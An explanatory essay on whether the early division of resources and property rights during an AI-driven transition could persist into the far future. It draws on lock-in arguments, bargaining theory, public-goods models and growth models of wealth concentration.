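# How the early division of resources and property rights could shape the long-run future

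## The claim and the ideas it rests on

The initial allocation of a resource is who holds what when people first divide it. For things that already have owners, such as farmland or company shares, the term here means who holds them when the transition to advanced AI begins. Economists and historians have long studied how such divisions shape the decades that follow. Some writers on the long-term future now ask whether decisions about ownership made in the next few decades can still matter in the distant future.

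The question arises now because of AI. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to do the work of human researchers would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. During such an intelligence explosion, with AI doing the research that improves AI, a country or company with a brief lead could take resources that its rivals did not yet think worth taking, such as mineral deposits, sites for power stations and eventually the energy and materials of space. Their precedent is Russia, which expanded its territory about fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better military technology, and which they think remains powerful largely because of that land. If the same thing happened on a larger scale, people could influence the far future by writing the rules for dividing new resources,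 without having to settle what anyone should value.

### Why most effects fade

The usual objection to any hope of this kind is that effects wash out. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) defines an action's effects as washing out by a time T if the action makes no more than a negligible predictable difference to the value of any time after T. This definition covers two cases. A division of property might not last, because heirs spend the money or a conqueror takes the land. It might also last and have large effects whose direction nobody could have foreseen. The philosopher David Thorstad separates these cases. According to Harris's *Summary: The scope of longtermism*, he calls the failure to persist "rapid diminution" and uses "washing out" only for persistent effects that we cannot predict.

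Webb (2021), in *Formalising the "washing out hypothesis"*, turned the worry into a model. An altruist chooses between a project with near-term benefits and one with long-term benefits, and receives a noisy signal about the value of each. The further away the benefit, the noisier the signal. If the noise grows fast enough, the near-term project is the better choice even when the long-term stakes are higher. The model seems to describe most charitable work fairly well. It fits less well where society can enter a state that it then tends to stay in, and permanent ownership, if it is possible, would be such a state.

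Schwitzgebel (2023) goes much further in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, arguing that we cannot justifiably believe that anything we can do now will have a non-negligible positive influence a billion or more years ahead. One of his arguments is that any action has some chance of producing infinitely many good and bad effects, which swamp the finite ones. This applies equally to every action, so it doesn't count against property rules in particular. His argument from cluelessness is more troubling here, because if it is right, we cannot even guess which actions are more likely to turn out well that far ahead. A reader who accepts all of this could still care about the next ten thousand years, and MacAskill says that "long-term" need not mean trillions of years.

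In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay in his series, MacAskill sets out three conditions an effect must meet to escape the objection. It must be path dependent, meaning that it depends on earlier events that could easily have gone otherwise. It must last, in expectation, for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime. And it must change the expected value of the future in a direction we can predict.

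Fortunes, borders and regimes have changed constantly throughout history, which looks like good evidence that nothing meets the second condition, but MacAskill argues that the causes of this change may stop. He compares it to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins, though the ball still settles in one slot. In the past, people died and could not fix the values of the next generation, the institutions they left behind drifted from their purposes, and new inventions and foreign rivals disrupted what remained. He expects advanced AI to weaken these forces, for instance by allowing indefinite lifespans or by enforcing a constitution exactly as its founders understood it.

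There is a simple piece of mathematics behind this, which MacAskill gives for states of society in general and which suits ownership just as well. Let h(t) be the risk per year, at time t, that a holder loses a holding. The probability of still having it at time t is

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(s) ds).

An owner who faces a constant 1% risk each year of losing a holding has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of keeping it for a thousand years. If the risk instead starts at 1% and falls as 0.01/(1 + t/10)², where t is the number of years, it reaches 0.25% after ten years. The total risk over all future time is then only 0.1, which gives the owner roughly a 90% chance of keeping the holding for ever. These numbers are invented, but they show why a long record of lost estates, which is evidence only about past risk, does not settle whether future owners could keep theirs. MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape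 velocity" for a government that uses ten years of security to make itself secure for the next twenty, and then for forty. Whether the risk to property would really fall that fast is an empirical question.

MacAskill doubts that people who accept the wash-out objection can make an exception for human extinction, as many of them do. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not rebuild civilisation. He also gives about even odds that aliens would eventually settle our part of the cosmos if nothing on Earth did. Preventing extinction would then mainly change who occupies the region. Anyone who still favours preventing it is judging which occupants would be better, and MacAskill sees no strong reason to allow that judgement but refuse one about whether, say, American or Chinese hegemony would be better.

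This argument counts somewhat against the sceptic's view, though perhaps less than MacAskill thinks. Humans and aliens might differ enough for us to judge which would create the better future, while two groups of shareholders do not. MacAskill replies that futures directed by different people probably vary dramatically in value. That may well be true, but we could still be unable to tell which futures are better.

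### Lock-in as a matter of degree

Much of this literature uses the term lock-in, which suggests a state society cannot leave. MacAskill points out that in many of the cases people worry about, a ruling group could change course at any time but never does. *What is lock in* credits Stafforini and Vandermerwe with a definition that requires only that some property of the world will very probably hold for a very long time, not that change be impossible. But definitions based on persistence do not easily cover a society stuck in an endless cycle of boom and bust, because its condition keeps changing even though its range of possible futures is narrow.

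MacAskill prefers the definition of lock-in in *AGI and Lock-in*, a report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (AGI is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do). Under this definition, a feature of the world becomes locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before that time and significantly less uncertain afterwards, when far fewer outcomes still have a non-trivial probability.

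On this definition, the feature can keep changing. If the United States or China came to dominate the world, its system of government might change many times over, but the event could still have ruled out most of the long-run outcomes that were possible before it. The definition also has no threshold. If an auction of mining sites raised one country's chance of holding most of them in a thousand years from 20% to 40%, that would be path dependence. If it raised the chance to 95%, most people would call it lock-in, but no particular figure in between marks the change. MacAskill therefore uses "lock-in" only as shorthand for a large amount of predictable path dependence.

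### Property rights and the things they cover

A property right, as used here, is an enforced claim to use a resource, exclude others from it and, usually, transfer it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) divides the standard title into a liberty to use the thing, a right to exclusive possession, a power to license others to use it, and a power to transfer the title to someone else. Alchian, in *Property Rights*, emphasizes the exclusive authority to decide how a resource is used, which a government can hold as well as a person. A treaty that gave one state control of an asteroid would therefore allocate property, just as a sale to a company would.

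Ordinary ownership has no end date. The legal scholar A. M. Honoré's list of eleven standard incidents of ownership, reproduced in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property*, includes "absence of term". Owners can also sell, give or bequeath what they have without anyone revisiting the original division, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a private property system as "self-perpetuating". After the first assignment, nobody has the job of reviewing the overall distribution unless a government does so separately through taxes or welfare.

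This permanence depends on other people, because a title is worth something only while someone enforces it. In the encyclopedia's example, Jennifer owns a steel factory, her employees occupy it to keep it running against her wishes, and she calls the police. Existing law also limits how far into the future owners can control their property. Under the rule against perpetuities, as Alchian explains it, owners may dictate the use of their property only for a limited number of years after their own death or the deaths of people now living. Because that period starts with a death, the rule would do little to limit an owner who never died.

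An allocation rule determines who gets a resource. *Rights-Based Management of Tuna Fisheries* (Libecap, 2006) compares three common ones. Under first possession, whoever reaches or uses an unowned resource first owns it. This rewards exploration and can reduce the need for later trading, but it may set off a wasteful rush. Equal shares, or equal chances in a lottery, avoid the rush and ease complaints about fairness, though the plots may be the wrong size and expensive to recombine. An auction raises revenue and gives the resource to whoever will pay most, provided the state can measure and enforce the rights it sells. According to *Property* (Munzer, 1998), few thinkers still defend first possession as a justification of ownership. It still tends to prevail where nobody has agreed on another rule.

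Each rule favors people who already have some advantage. MacAskill notes that if star systems go to whoever finds them, the groups with the most power when settlement begins will get them, and if they go to the highest bidder, the richest will. A faulty first allocation is also difficult to repair, because many people soon have a stake in it. This is a major lesson Libecap draws from studying minerals, timber, grazing land, farmland and water in the American West. His evidence covers about a century and a half, which is very short compared with the periods MacAskill has in mind.

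The resources at stake also differ in how long they last. Compute, meaning the chips and data centres used to train and run AI, wears out or becomes obsolete within years, so a lead in chips has lasting effects only if its holder converts it into something more durable before then. Company shares last as long as the company, and they would matter more if AI replaced most labour. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that, without redistribution, most income would then come from owning capital and land, and people who don't own these would find it increasingly hard to catch up through work. Land and good sites for power stations do not wear out, although their owners can ruin them. A useful orbit lasts longer than any satellite in it.

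Star systems are durable too, and nobody owns them yet. Lawyers call unowned things *res nullius*, and Bouckaert (1999) surveys economic theories about which rule should bring them into ownership. MacAskill thinks that almost all the resources anyone will ever use are outside the solar system, so the largest stakes are there. The boldest version of the claim is therefore that chips could be converted into wealth, wealth into an early lead in space, and that lead into ownership of stars.

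### Four links

For an early division of resources to matter in the distant future, four things have to be true.

1. The division could go differently. If geography or technology would hand the same share to the same holders under any rule, there is nothing to influence.
2. Holders keep their share or pass it on, so that the later distribution still depends on the first one.
3. Who holds a resource changes how it is used.
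4. We can tell, now, which division is better.

The first two apply MacAskill's conditions of contingency and persistence to property. His remaining condition, a predictable change in the value of the future, becomes two conditions because owners trade. According to the Coase theorem, if rights are clear and bargaining is costless, resources end up in efficient use no matter who held them first. A division could then last forever without changing, at least in some cases, how anyone uses the resource.

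The idea that an early division of resources would persist has had the most attention. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of his essay, argues that if star systems are much easier to defend than to seize, the first owners could keep them indefinitely, and that the final pattern of ownership would depend heavily on the first even after sales and gifts. One reader objected that immortal owners with conflicting values might fight until some wiped out others. The outcome would then depend on something like natural selection, with the first division only as its starting point. The strength of this objection depends on how hard it is to attack.

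Judging which division is better may be the hardest part, and it is where Schwitzgebel's point about cluelessness applies. But this doesn't require identifying the ideal owner, since it could be enough to know that many holders are better than one. MacAskill's discussion of dictators gives some reason to think so. Dictators face no pressure to defend their moral views against opponents, and their rule gives up the gains from compromise between people with different values.

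Someone who is 70% confident of each of the four links, and treats them as independent, should be only 24% confident that all four hold. At 90% each, that rises to 66%. The links are probably not independent, and stakes this large could justify attention at much lower odds, but an argument for one link does not establish the others.

### Fixing who decides

Working on ownership appeals partly because it seems not to require choosing a particular vision of the ideal future. MacAskill thinks committing to one now would be a great mistake, given how little we know about what the ideal future would be. An allocation settles who decides about a resource but leaves open what they will want. Holders can change their minds, persuade one another, or give things away. MacAskill says in a footnote that if strong defences froze all ownership, that alone would not lock in the world's future, because ideas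 can spread without any shift in power or property.

A few months earlier, MacAskill and Moorhouse had written that the initial allocation of star systems would become "locked-in indefinitely". The two statements are compatible because the definition from *AGI and Lock-in* applies to one feature of the world at a time. Ownership of the stars could be settled while what they are used for could still change.

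That may not be very reassuring, because a permanent title itself locks in decision-making power, and everyone without a share has to persuade those who have one. Fixing who decides is also harder to separate from fixing what they value under the conditions that make permanent ownership plausible. If owners live indefinitely or can choose their successors' values, then choosing the owners does much to determine the values, especially when there are few owners. An allocation rule could avoid granting permanent titles, for example by offering leases or releasing a resource in portions over time, but it would give up some of the security that makes owners willing to invest.

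## When trade undoes an initial division: bargaining theory

The Coase theorem, which grew out of the economist Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), implies that trade can make the initial division of rights to a resource irrelevant to how people use it. Its conditions are strict. Everyone must know who holds which rights, and someone must enforce those rights and any deal about them. Finding a partner, bargaining and checking compliance must take no time, effort or money. Each party must also know enough about the other to recognise a deal that suits both. Under these conditions, people keep trading until no further trade could benefit both sides, which makes the outcome efficient.

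Suppose a power company and a farmer both want a riverside site, which would earn the company $8 million or the farmer $5 million. If the company gets the site first, it builds a power station, because the farmer cannot offer enough to buy it out. If the farmer gets the site first, the company buys it for between $5 million and $8 million and builds the same power station. But if surveys and legal fees cost more than $3 million, the sale would not go ahead, and the farmer would keep farming the site.

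The theorem concerns only the use of the site. It does not show that initial ownership is irrelevant, as people sometimes think. The farmer is $6.5 million richer in one case than in the other, and the first assignment also determines whose values guide how that money is spent. If the farmer would give it to a monastery and the company's shareholders would spend it on yachts, then the monastery gets the money only if the farmer is the first owner, even though the site is used the same way in both cases.

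Even the claim about use needs a qualification, because what people will pay for something depends on how rich they are. Suppose that instead of the farmer there is a woman who loves the site as a meadow. She has $10 million in savings, each doubling of her money is worth the same to her, and she values having the meadow as much as one doubling. If the company owned the site, she would pay at most $5 million for it, half her savings, and the company would refuse. If she owned it, she would want at least $10 million, which the company would not pay. Bargaining is free and the outcome is efficient in both cases, but the site ends up as a power station if the company owned it first and as a meadow if she did.

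Economists call this a wealth effect. It is usually small when the asset is a small part of what people own, but it could be very large for star systems, because a group that received none would have almost nothing to trade for one. Land lotteries and tradable pollution permits give some evidence of how far trade undoes an arbitrary first assignment, but neither allocated most of the wealth that would ever exist.

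### Parties with nothing to trade

In *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay in the *Better Futures* series, MacAskill and Moorhouse say that trade would probably achieve very little if people do not mind when they receive resources and have linear preferences, meaning that they value each further unit of a resource as much as the last.

Suppose two groups hold 70 and 30 of the 100 reachable galaxies, and each wants as many galaxies as possible devoted to the worship of its own god. Any galaxy one group gains is one the other loses, so no transfer could benefit both, and the division stays at 70/30 however easy bargaining becomes.

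The groups might still agree to use some galaxies in a way that partly satisfies both. Let h be the fraction of a galaxy's best possible value that each group gets from this shared use. If each group converts one galaxy, it gives up 1 and receives h from each of the two converted galaxies, so both gain whenever h is more than one half. If h is 0.9 and each group converts 30 galaxies, their scores would rise from 70 and 30 to 94 and 54, without any galaxy changing owners.

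MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that such hybrids are possible, but call mutual gains "especially unlikely" because each view's ideal use of resources may be very specific. People with similar views could have the least to gain from trading with each other. Two believers who agree that worship is what matters but worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

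Few people today have linear preferences over galaxies. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect these preferences to become more common, since enormously rich people will have satisfied most of their other wants, and reflection with the help of superintelligent AI might also lead people towards such views. This is speculative, but the first division matters most if linear preferences do become common.

### Near and far, soon and late

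Trade becomes possible again when people want different things. One group might care about our part of the universe while another is indifferent to location. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine most people turning the Milky Way into a pleasant version of the society they already want, while a minority of total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible, take all the other galaxies. Both groups could then get nearly everything they want.

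How much the first division matters here depends on how small the smaller share is. Suppose there are 10 nearby galaxies and 90 distant ones. The first group wants only nearby galaxies, while the second values all 100 equally. If the first group starts with 30% of each kind, it has 3 nearby galaxies and 27 distant ones, and it can swap distant galaxies for the 7 nearby ones it lacks. If it starts with only 1% of each kind, it can trade for at most another 0.9 of a nearby galaxy, for a total of one. A starting share of a little over 10% is enough to get all 10. With preferences like these, ensuring that every group has something matters much more than making shares equal.

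Trading future resources for present ones can have more drastic results. Someone who discounts the future at 2% a year values a resource in 200 years at about a fiftieth of the same resource today, so they would sell the later one cheaply to someone who does not discount. After enough of these sales, patient owners would hold nearly everything in the distant future.

Attitudes to risk could have a similar effect. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), by Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor, suggests that people with linear preferences would trade safe resources near Earth for larger claims further out, which are riskier because aliens might already occupy those regions. People whose wants are easier to satisfy would keep the safe resources and end up with a small part of the total. If so, trade would tend to leave most resources with the people with linear preferences, who would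 then have the least reason to trade with one another.

The timing of a bargain also matters. People who are not yet rich might happily give up distant galaxies in return for security and comfort. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that once people have those, their remaining preferences may be linear in resources and much harder to satisfy. Trade can therefore change holdings a great deal, but what people already own limits what they can trade.

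### Oil, steel and a larger total

Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever* (2026), reply that the linear-preferences argument wrongly treats the total as fixed. One civilisation could specialise in propulsion and another in turning matter into computers. Both would get more by trading than by doing everything themselves, partly because more of the cosmos moves out of reach with every year of delay. Because of comparative advantage, both can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. New inventions could also let each civilisation do more with what it already has.

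This seems right, but a larger total need not change the shares. Suppose an invention doubles what anyone can do with a galaxy. The groups with 70 and 30 can now achieve what would once have taken 140 and 60, so the ratio is the same. If the smaller group made the invention and charged the larger group half of what the larger group gained, the figures would be 105 and 95. If the larger group made it and charged the smaller group half of what the smaller group gained, they would be 155 and 45.

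In the standard model of bargaining, due to the mathematician John Nash, two parties who can freely transfer value each get what they would have had without a deal, plus half of the gain from making one. If specialisation were worth another 100 galaxies, our two groups would end up with the equivalent of 120 and 80. The smaller group's share would rise from 30% to 40%, but a group that began with ten fewer galaxies would still finish with ten fewer.

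A larger total may also make people less inclined to fight over shares. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* considers a thousandfold increase in total resources for people with logarithmic utility, who value each doubling of their resources equally. Someone who now has half of everything, and keeps half, gains about 6.9 units on a natural-log scale. Taking 90% instead would add only another 0.6. But for someone with linear preferences, the extra 40% would be worth 400 times everything that existed before.

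Goldstein and Salib also cite Rockefeller and Carnegie, who had huge early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Owning most of a resource did not give anyone a monopoly on new ways to use it, and an owner who hoards a resource encourages other people to invent substitutes. Governments can also intervene, as the United States did when it broke up Standard Oil.

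It is unclear how far this applies to space. A company can lose its market without its owners losing their fortunes, because they can sell their shares and buy something else. Oil has substitutes because energy can come from other sources, but any substitute for matter and energy in general would itself have to be made of matter or energy. And if AI does most of the inventing, outsiders who want to undercut an established owner may first have to rent chips from that owner.

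The economic theory that Goldstein and Salib rely on also has a difficulty. The first fundamental theorem of welfare economics is that competitive markets reach an efficient outcome if nothing interferes with them. The second is that a society can reach any efficient outcome by starting from a suitable distribution and letting people trade. Together, they imply that the initial distribution determines which efficient outcome a society reaches, and some of those outcomes might be dreadful. Goldstein and Salib answer that democracies can redistribute through taxes. That may well be enough on Earth, but it assumes a government able to tax the owners.

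Goldstein and Salib also measure social welfare by how well people's preferences are satisfied. On that view, owners with fixed and selfish values do little harm as long as markets and democracy work well. They acknowledge that fixed values would be more worrying if welfare consisted of something else, such as pleasure or friendship.

### The case against dividing everything equally

MacAskill and Moorhouse have raised the ideas of owning space in common and of dividing it equally among everyone, but endorse neither. Goldstein and Salib oppose both. They argue that common ownership weakens the incentive to put a resource to use, and that equal division breaks it into pieces that someone then has to reassemble. They prefer clear, individual, medium-sized holdings, even if these go to whoever seizes them first.

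The worry about dividing resources into small pieces comes from the legal scholar Michael Heller. In 1998 he described the "tragedy of the anticommons", in which a resource goes unused because too many people can block its use. His best-known example was Moscow after communism, where shops stood empty while traders sold goods from kiosks on the pavement outside. If a project needs 100 plots, and each owner is 99% likely to accept a reasonable price, the chance that all of them accept is only 37%. Each owner also has a reason to hold out, since the last one to agree can demand most of the profit.

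This objection is in tension with another of Goldstein and Salib's arguments, that AI will greatly reduce the cost of making deals. If it does, reassembling small plots will become easier, and equal division will lose much of its disadvantage. Some owners would still hold out, because they could still hide the lowest price they would accept.

### If bargaining becomes nearly free

In *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues explain why deals might become cheaper to make. Learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking compliance all take human labour, and AI agents (software that acts on someone's behalf) could do them very cheaply. An agent could run many negotiations at once and begin them long before a person would bother. Shahidi and colleagues do not consider superintelligence, and they do not expect every friction to disappear. For example,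 agents that can apply for any job for free may flood employers with applications. Many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, but those differences largely persisted.

They also point out that efficiency does not determine who receives the gains. That may depend partly on who supplies the agents. A shopping platform's own agent could steer customers towards whatever benefits the platform. If agents bargain better with more compute, the rich could get better terms than the poor, although Shahidi and colleagues expect the advantage of extra compute to diminish.

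Goldstein and Salib go further, describing a Coasean singularity in which people bargain away any inefficiency, so allocation becomes largely a question of who starts with what. This is a considerable concession, because they also think early holdings need not determine later ones. A bad allocation makes some people poorer and, when transaction costs are high, also wastes resources. If those costs fall to nearly zero, the waste disappears and an allocation rule mainly decides who gets what.

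If binding commitments were easy to make, threats would be easier to make too. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine Alice threatening to mistreat animals unless Bob, who cares about them, gives up some of his resources. People with good values may be less willing to make such threats, and could lose most of their holdings even if no threat is ever carried out. A fair division might therefore not stay fair for long if extortion is as easy as trade. If people did carry out their threats, using 1% of all resources to do the worst they could, and if bad things weigh a hundred times as much as good ones, the future would be worse than nothing.

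### Shared goods that nobody pays for

Some deals fail even when negotiating takes no time or effort, because too many people have to take part. Forethought focuses mainly on moral public goods, things that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to distant poverty. Once such a good exists, everyone who wanted it is satisfied, including those who contributed nothing.

In Forethought's example, a million people own a galaxy each. They can spend it on something only they value, such as simulations of themselves, or on something all of them value, such as a flourishing civilisation. We can write each person's utility as

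uᵢ = xᵢ + kg,

where xᵢ is what person i spends on private projects, g is what everybody together spends on the shared good, and k is how much a person cares about the shared good compared with private projects. Someone acting alone gets 1 from a unit spent privately and only k from a unit spent on the shared good. If all N people agree to contribute together, each unit a person gives up brings N units of the shared good, worth Nk. With k at one thousandth and N at a million, the agreement makes everyone a thousand times better off by their own standards.

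The idea goes back at least to Milton Friedman, but the name comes from Paul Christiano's post *moral public goods*. One commenter complained that his example needed people to be just barely charitable enough to support redistribution. This is less of a coincidence in a large population, because with a million people, k can be anywhere between one millionth and one.

Forethought also calculates what would happen to $100 trillion if people wanted some basic goods, with diminishing returns, and cared five billion times as much about private projects as about the shared good.

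| Who holds the money | Basic goods | Private projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Dividing the money equally won't get the shared good funded unless people can also coordinate, and voluntary contracts may not be enough. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs will fail if one person refuses. If 90% is enough, one person's signature will almost never make the difference in a large population, so each person has little reason to sign. People might even change their own values so that they no longer want the good, and leave others to pay for it. Forethought therefore favours spreading resources widely under a government that can tax people for goods they vote for. Goldstein and Salib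 are optimistic about that arrangement, because leaders who need the support of a large part of the population can win it most cheaply by funding things that benefit everyone.

The result depends on people's preferences. If both private and shared spending have diminishing returns, a single owner may fund more of the shared good than many owners who cannot coordinate, because one person runs out of worthwhile private spending sooner than a billion people do. For some preferences, a single owner funds more than even many owners who can coordinate. And if people devote a fixed fraction of their resources to shared goods regardless of how much good it does, as Forethought thinks many do today, neither the number of owners nor their ability to coordinate affects the total funding.

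## Growth models and who holds compute and wealth now

Shares of the world's wealth can change even if nobody trades, because some people's wealth grows faster than other people's. Suppose one holder has a share s of all wealth. Dividing that holder's wealth by everyone else's gives the odds, s/(1 − s). If the holder's wealth grows at a rate gA and everyone else's at gB, then after t years the odds are

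s(t)/(1 − s(t)) = [s(0)/(1 − s(0))] × exp((gA − gB)t).

Only the difference between the two rates matters. Someone who starts with 1% of all wealth would later have these shares:

| Growth compared with everyone else's | After 100 years | After 300 years |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 1% | 1% |
| 2 percentage points faster | 7% | 80% |
| 2 percentage points slower | 0.14% | 0.0025% |

A holder's share therefore stays the same only if their wealth grows, after spending, taxes and losses, exactly as fast as everyone else's. A head start can last a long time. If one family is ten times as rich as another, and the poorer family's wealth grows 2 percentage points a year faster, the poorer family needs 115 years to catch up. If it grows 10 points faster, they need 23. Growth after AGI could be much faster than today's, and if the gaps between people's growth rates widened too, changes in relative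 wealth that now take a century might take a decade or two.

It also matters whether the same people stay ahead. According to *On the frequency of economic surprises*, Larry Summers and his co-authors found in 1994 that countries that did well in one decade were no more likely to do well in the next. Suppose fortunes behave the same way, and each decade our 1% holder's growth rate leads or lags by a new amount, typically about 2 percentage points a year. After 300 years, the holder's share would have roughly a two-in-three chance of being between 0.3% and 3%, so the first division would be a fairly good guide to the later one. It would be a poor guide if something permanent, such as a family's patience, set the growth rates.

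### Why some fortunes grow faster

For someone who lives off capital, wealth grows at roughly the after-tax return minus the fraction of wealth spent each year. If two families both earn 5% after tax, but one spends 1% of its wealth a year and the other spends 3%, their wealth grows at about 4% and 2%, which is the 2-point gap in the table.

Frank Ramsey conjectured in the 1920s that patient people would eventually own all the capital. Mitra and Sorger (2013) proved this for an economy with a fixed number of households that discount the future at different rates and cannot borrow. The most patient household keeps saving even when returns are too low for the others to save. The others spend what they have, and after a finite time the most patient household owns all the capital.

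In Mitra and Sorger's model, the most patient household ends up owning all the capital however it was divided at the start, which counts against the idea that early divisions last. But households in models of this kind usually earn wages as well, so a patient family can begin with nothing and save. If wages became negligible, a family without capital would have little to save, however patient it was.

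In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin model an economy that new people enter with no capital. They find that the most patient people may still end up owning everything when capital and labour are substitutes, but that in other cases less patient people keep some capital too.

Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, studies philanthropists who fund the same public good but discount the future differently. In a range of cases, the patient ones invest all their money for long periods while the others spend. The patient funder's benefit from investing this way, rather than spending at a compromise rate, can become arbitrarily large as its initial share of the funds approaches zero. A small foundation that waits could eventually become the main funder of its cause, unless someone taxes or seizes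 its money first.

Returns also differ between investors. In their essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, published at the end of 2025, Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel cite the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones between 1980 and 2010. Large investors can hire better managers and buy into private companies. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%, partly because outsiders find it hard to value a company whose main asset is secret technology. If returns rise with wealth, the initial division of wealth matters more, because the fortunes of people who start out richer also grow faster.

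AI could narrow this gap by giving everyone a good financial adviser, although a larger budget might still buy better advice. People would still differ in how much risk they took. Suppose an investment either gains 80% or loses 50% each year, with equal chances. Its average return is 15%, yet someone who puts everything into it typically loses about 5% a year, because a gain of 80% followed by a loss of 50% leaves 90% of the original sum. Someone who keeps 37.5% of their wealth in it and the rest in cash, rebalancing every year, typically gains almost 3%. This is the Kelly fraction, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Trammell and Patel note that if everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, people who invest in roughly this way will almost certainly own nearly everything in the end.

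Inheritance usually makes wealth less concentrated. If a family splits its fortune between two children every thirty years, each heir's share grows 2.3 percentage points a year more slowly than the undivided fortune would, unless the children marry people who are just as rich. Some heirs also squander what they inherit. Trusts can prevent this by giving descendants an income without the right to spend the capital, and Trammell and Patel expect such arrangements to become more popular when nobody can earn back a lost fortune. American foundations must spend at least 5% of their assets a year, but that would hardly slow their growth if returns were several times higher.

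An extra tax of 2% a year on a large fortune would cancel a 2-point lead in its annual growth, but the owner might invest in another country instead. Suppose someone has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one raises its taxes, so they put all new investment into the other. At a 5% return, it takes about a decade before the low-tax country has twice as much of the capital. At a 100% return, it takes less than a year. Faster growth would make a tax on capital more necessary for anyone who wants to limit inequality, but without an international agreement, it would also make the tax easier to avoid.

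### When growth speeds up

Until now the growth rates have been constant. If an economy grows faster as it gets bigger, a small lead widens without any difference in saving or skill. Take an economy of size x that follows the equation

x′ = x²,

so that its growth rate, x′/x, is equal to its size. If it starts at x₀, its size at time t is x₀/(1 − x₀t). Compare one economy that starts at 1 with another that starts at 0.9:

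| Time | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 8.3 | 12 |

At t = 1 the larger economy would be infinite and the smaller one would have reached only 9. No real economy can become infinite, so the equation must stop applying before then, but the ratio of the larger economy to the smaller one could become very large first.

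In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson applies an equation of this type to countries. AGI and capable robots would let a richer country buy more workers, which it cannot simply do now, and those workers would produce the output to pay for still more. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth very much. If it does, though, the leading country might, without attacking anyone, reach 99% of world output and gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all others.

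Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if the other three-quarters traded freely among themselves, they would grow as one larger economy, faster than the United States. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output first. Davidson thinks this is plausible because Britain's share rose about eightfold during the industrial revolution. He estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. (A quarter cannot rise eightfold, but multiplying the ratio of US output to the rest of the world's by eight, from 1:3 to 8:3, gives a share of 73%.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

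No country can make everything it needs, and advanced chips depend on suppliers around the world. In Davidson's illustration, cutting off trade might temporarily reduce everyone's output to a third of its previous level. A leader with over half of total output would still have over half afterwards, and the loss might seem small if its economy could double every few weeks.

Davidson finds the spread of technology a more serious problem. Followers can copy what leaders have to discover, which is partly how Japan and China grew so quickly in the twentieth century. AI companies would also have strong reasons to sell their services abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. If an American AI taught a German company to build robots, the robots would be in Germany. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the others only through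 a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. A trading bloc or a group that had staged a coup might make such an effort.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thinks leaks would become much rarer once AIs did all the sensitive research, since no human would know the secrets. That could well be true of algorithms, but anyone who buys a robot can still take it apart to learn how it works.

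The winners also risk being left behind later. If 51 of 100 equally rich people form a bloc and leave 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the other 25. People who foresee this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson doubts that this risk would deter a single country, whose government can prevent a split, or a bloc with a shared ideology.

Davidson also considers whether one company could do it, and thinks this unlikely but "strikingly plausible". If a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquired $1 trillion of physical capital and doubled it every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, compared with the roughly $400 trillion that the rest of the world has now. Davidson originally expected capital to double in about a year just after AGI, which would be too slow. He has since said that the relevant AI would be more capable than the AI available just after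 AGI, which makes the scenario more plausible.

If growth accelerates like this, a small difference in the early division could matter a lot, especially near the threshold of half of world output. A bloc that began with 55% might pull away from everyone else, while one with 45% might fall behind. But the leader would have to keep its technology from spreading, which no leading economy has managed for long. Fast growth also eventually runs into physical limits, and followers could then catch up unless the leader had already taken a resource they could not replace, such as most of the solar system's energy.

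### Capital after AGI

Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow over generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. A factory that adds machines without workers soon has idle machines, so returns fall and wages rise as capital accumulates. This is why capital's share of income in rich countries has mostly stayed between 20% and 40%. They believe AI will remove this check on inequality. Once robots can run the machines and build more robots, extra capital remains useful and nearly all income goes to the owners of capital.

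Trammell and Patel start from a very unequal distribution. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything, is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. If everyone then faced the same taxes and returns, saved at the same rate and suffered no shocks, income inequality would stabilise, perhaps at 0.95. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Since the rich will probably save more and earn more, Trammell and Patel expect inequality to keep rising until nearly everything belongs to those who were wealthiest at the transition, or to the most patient and best invested among them.

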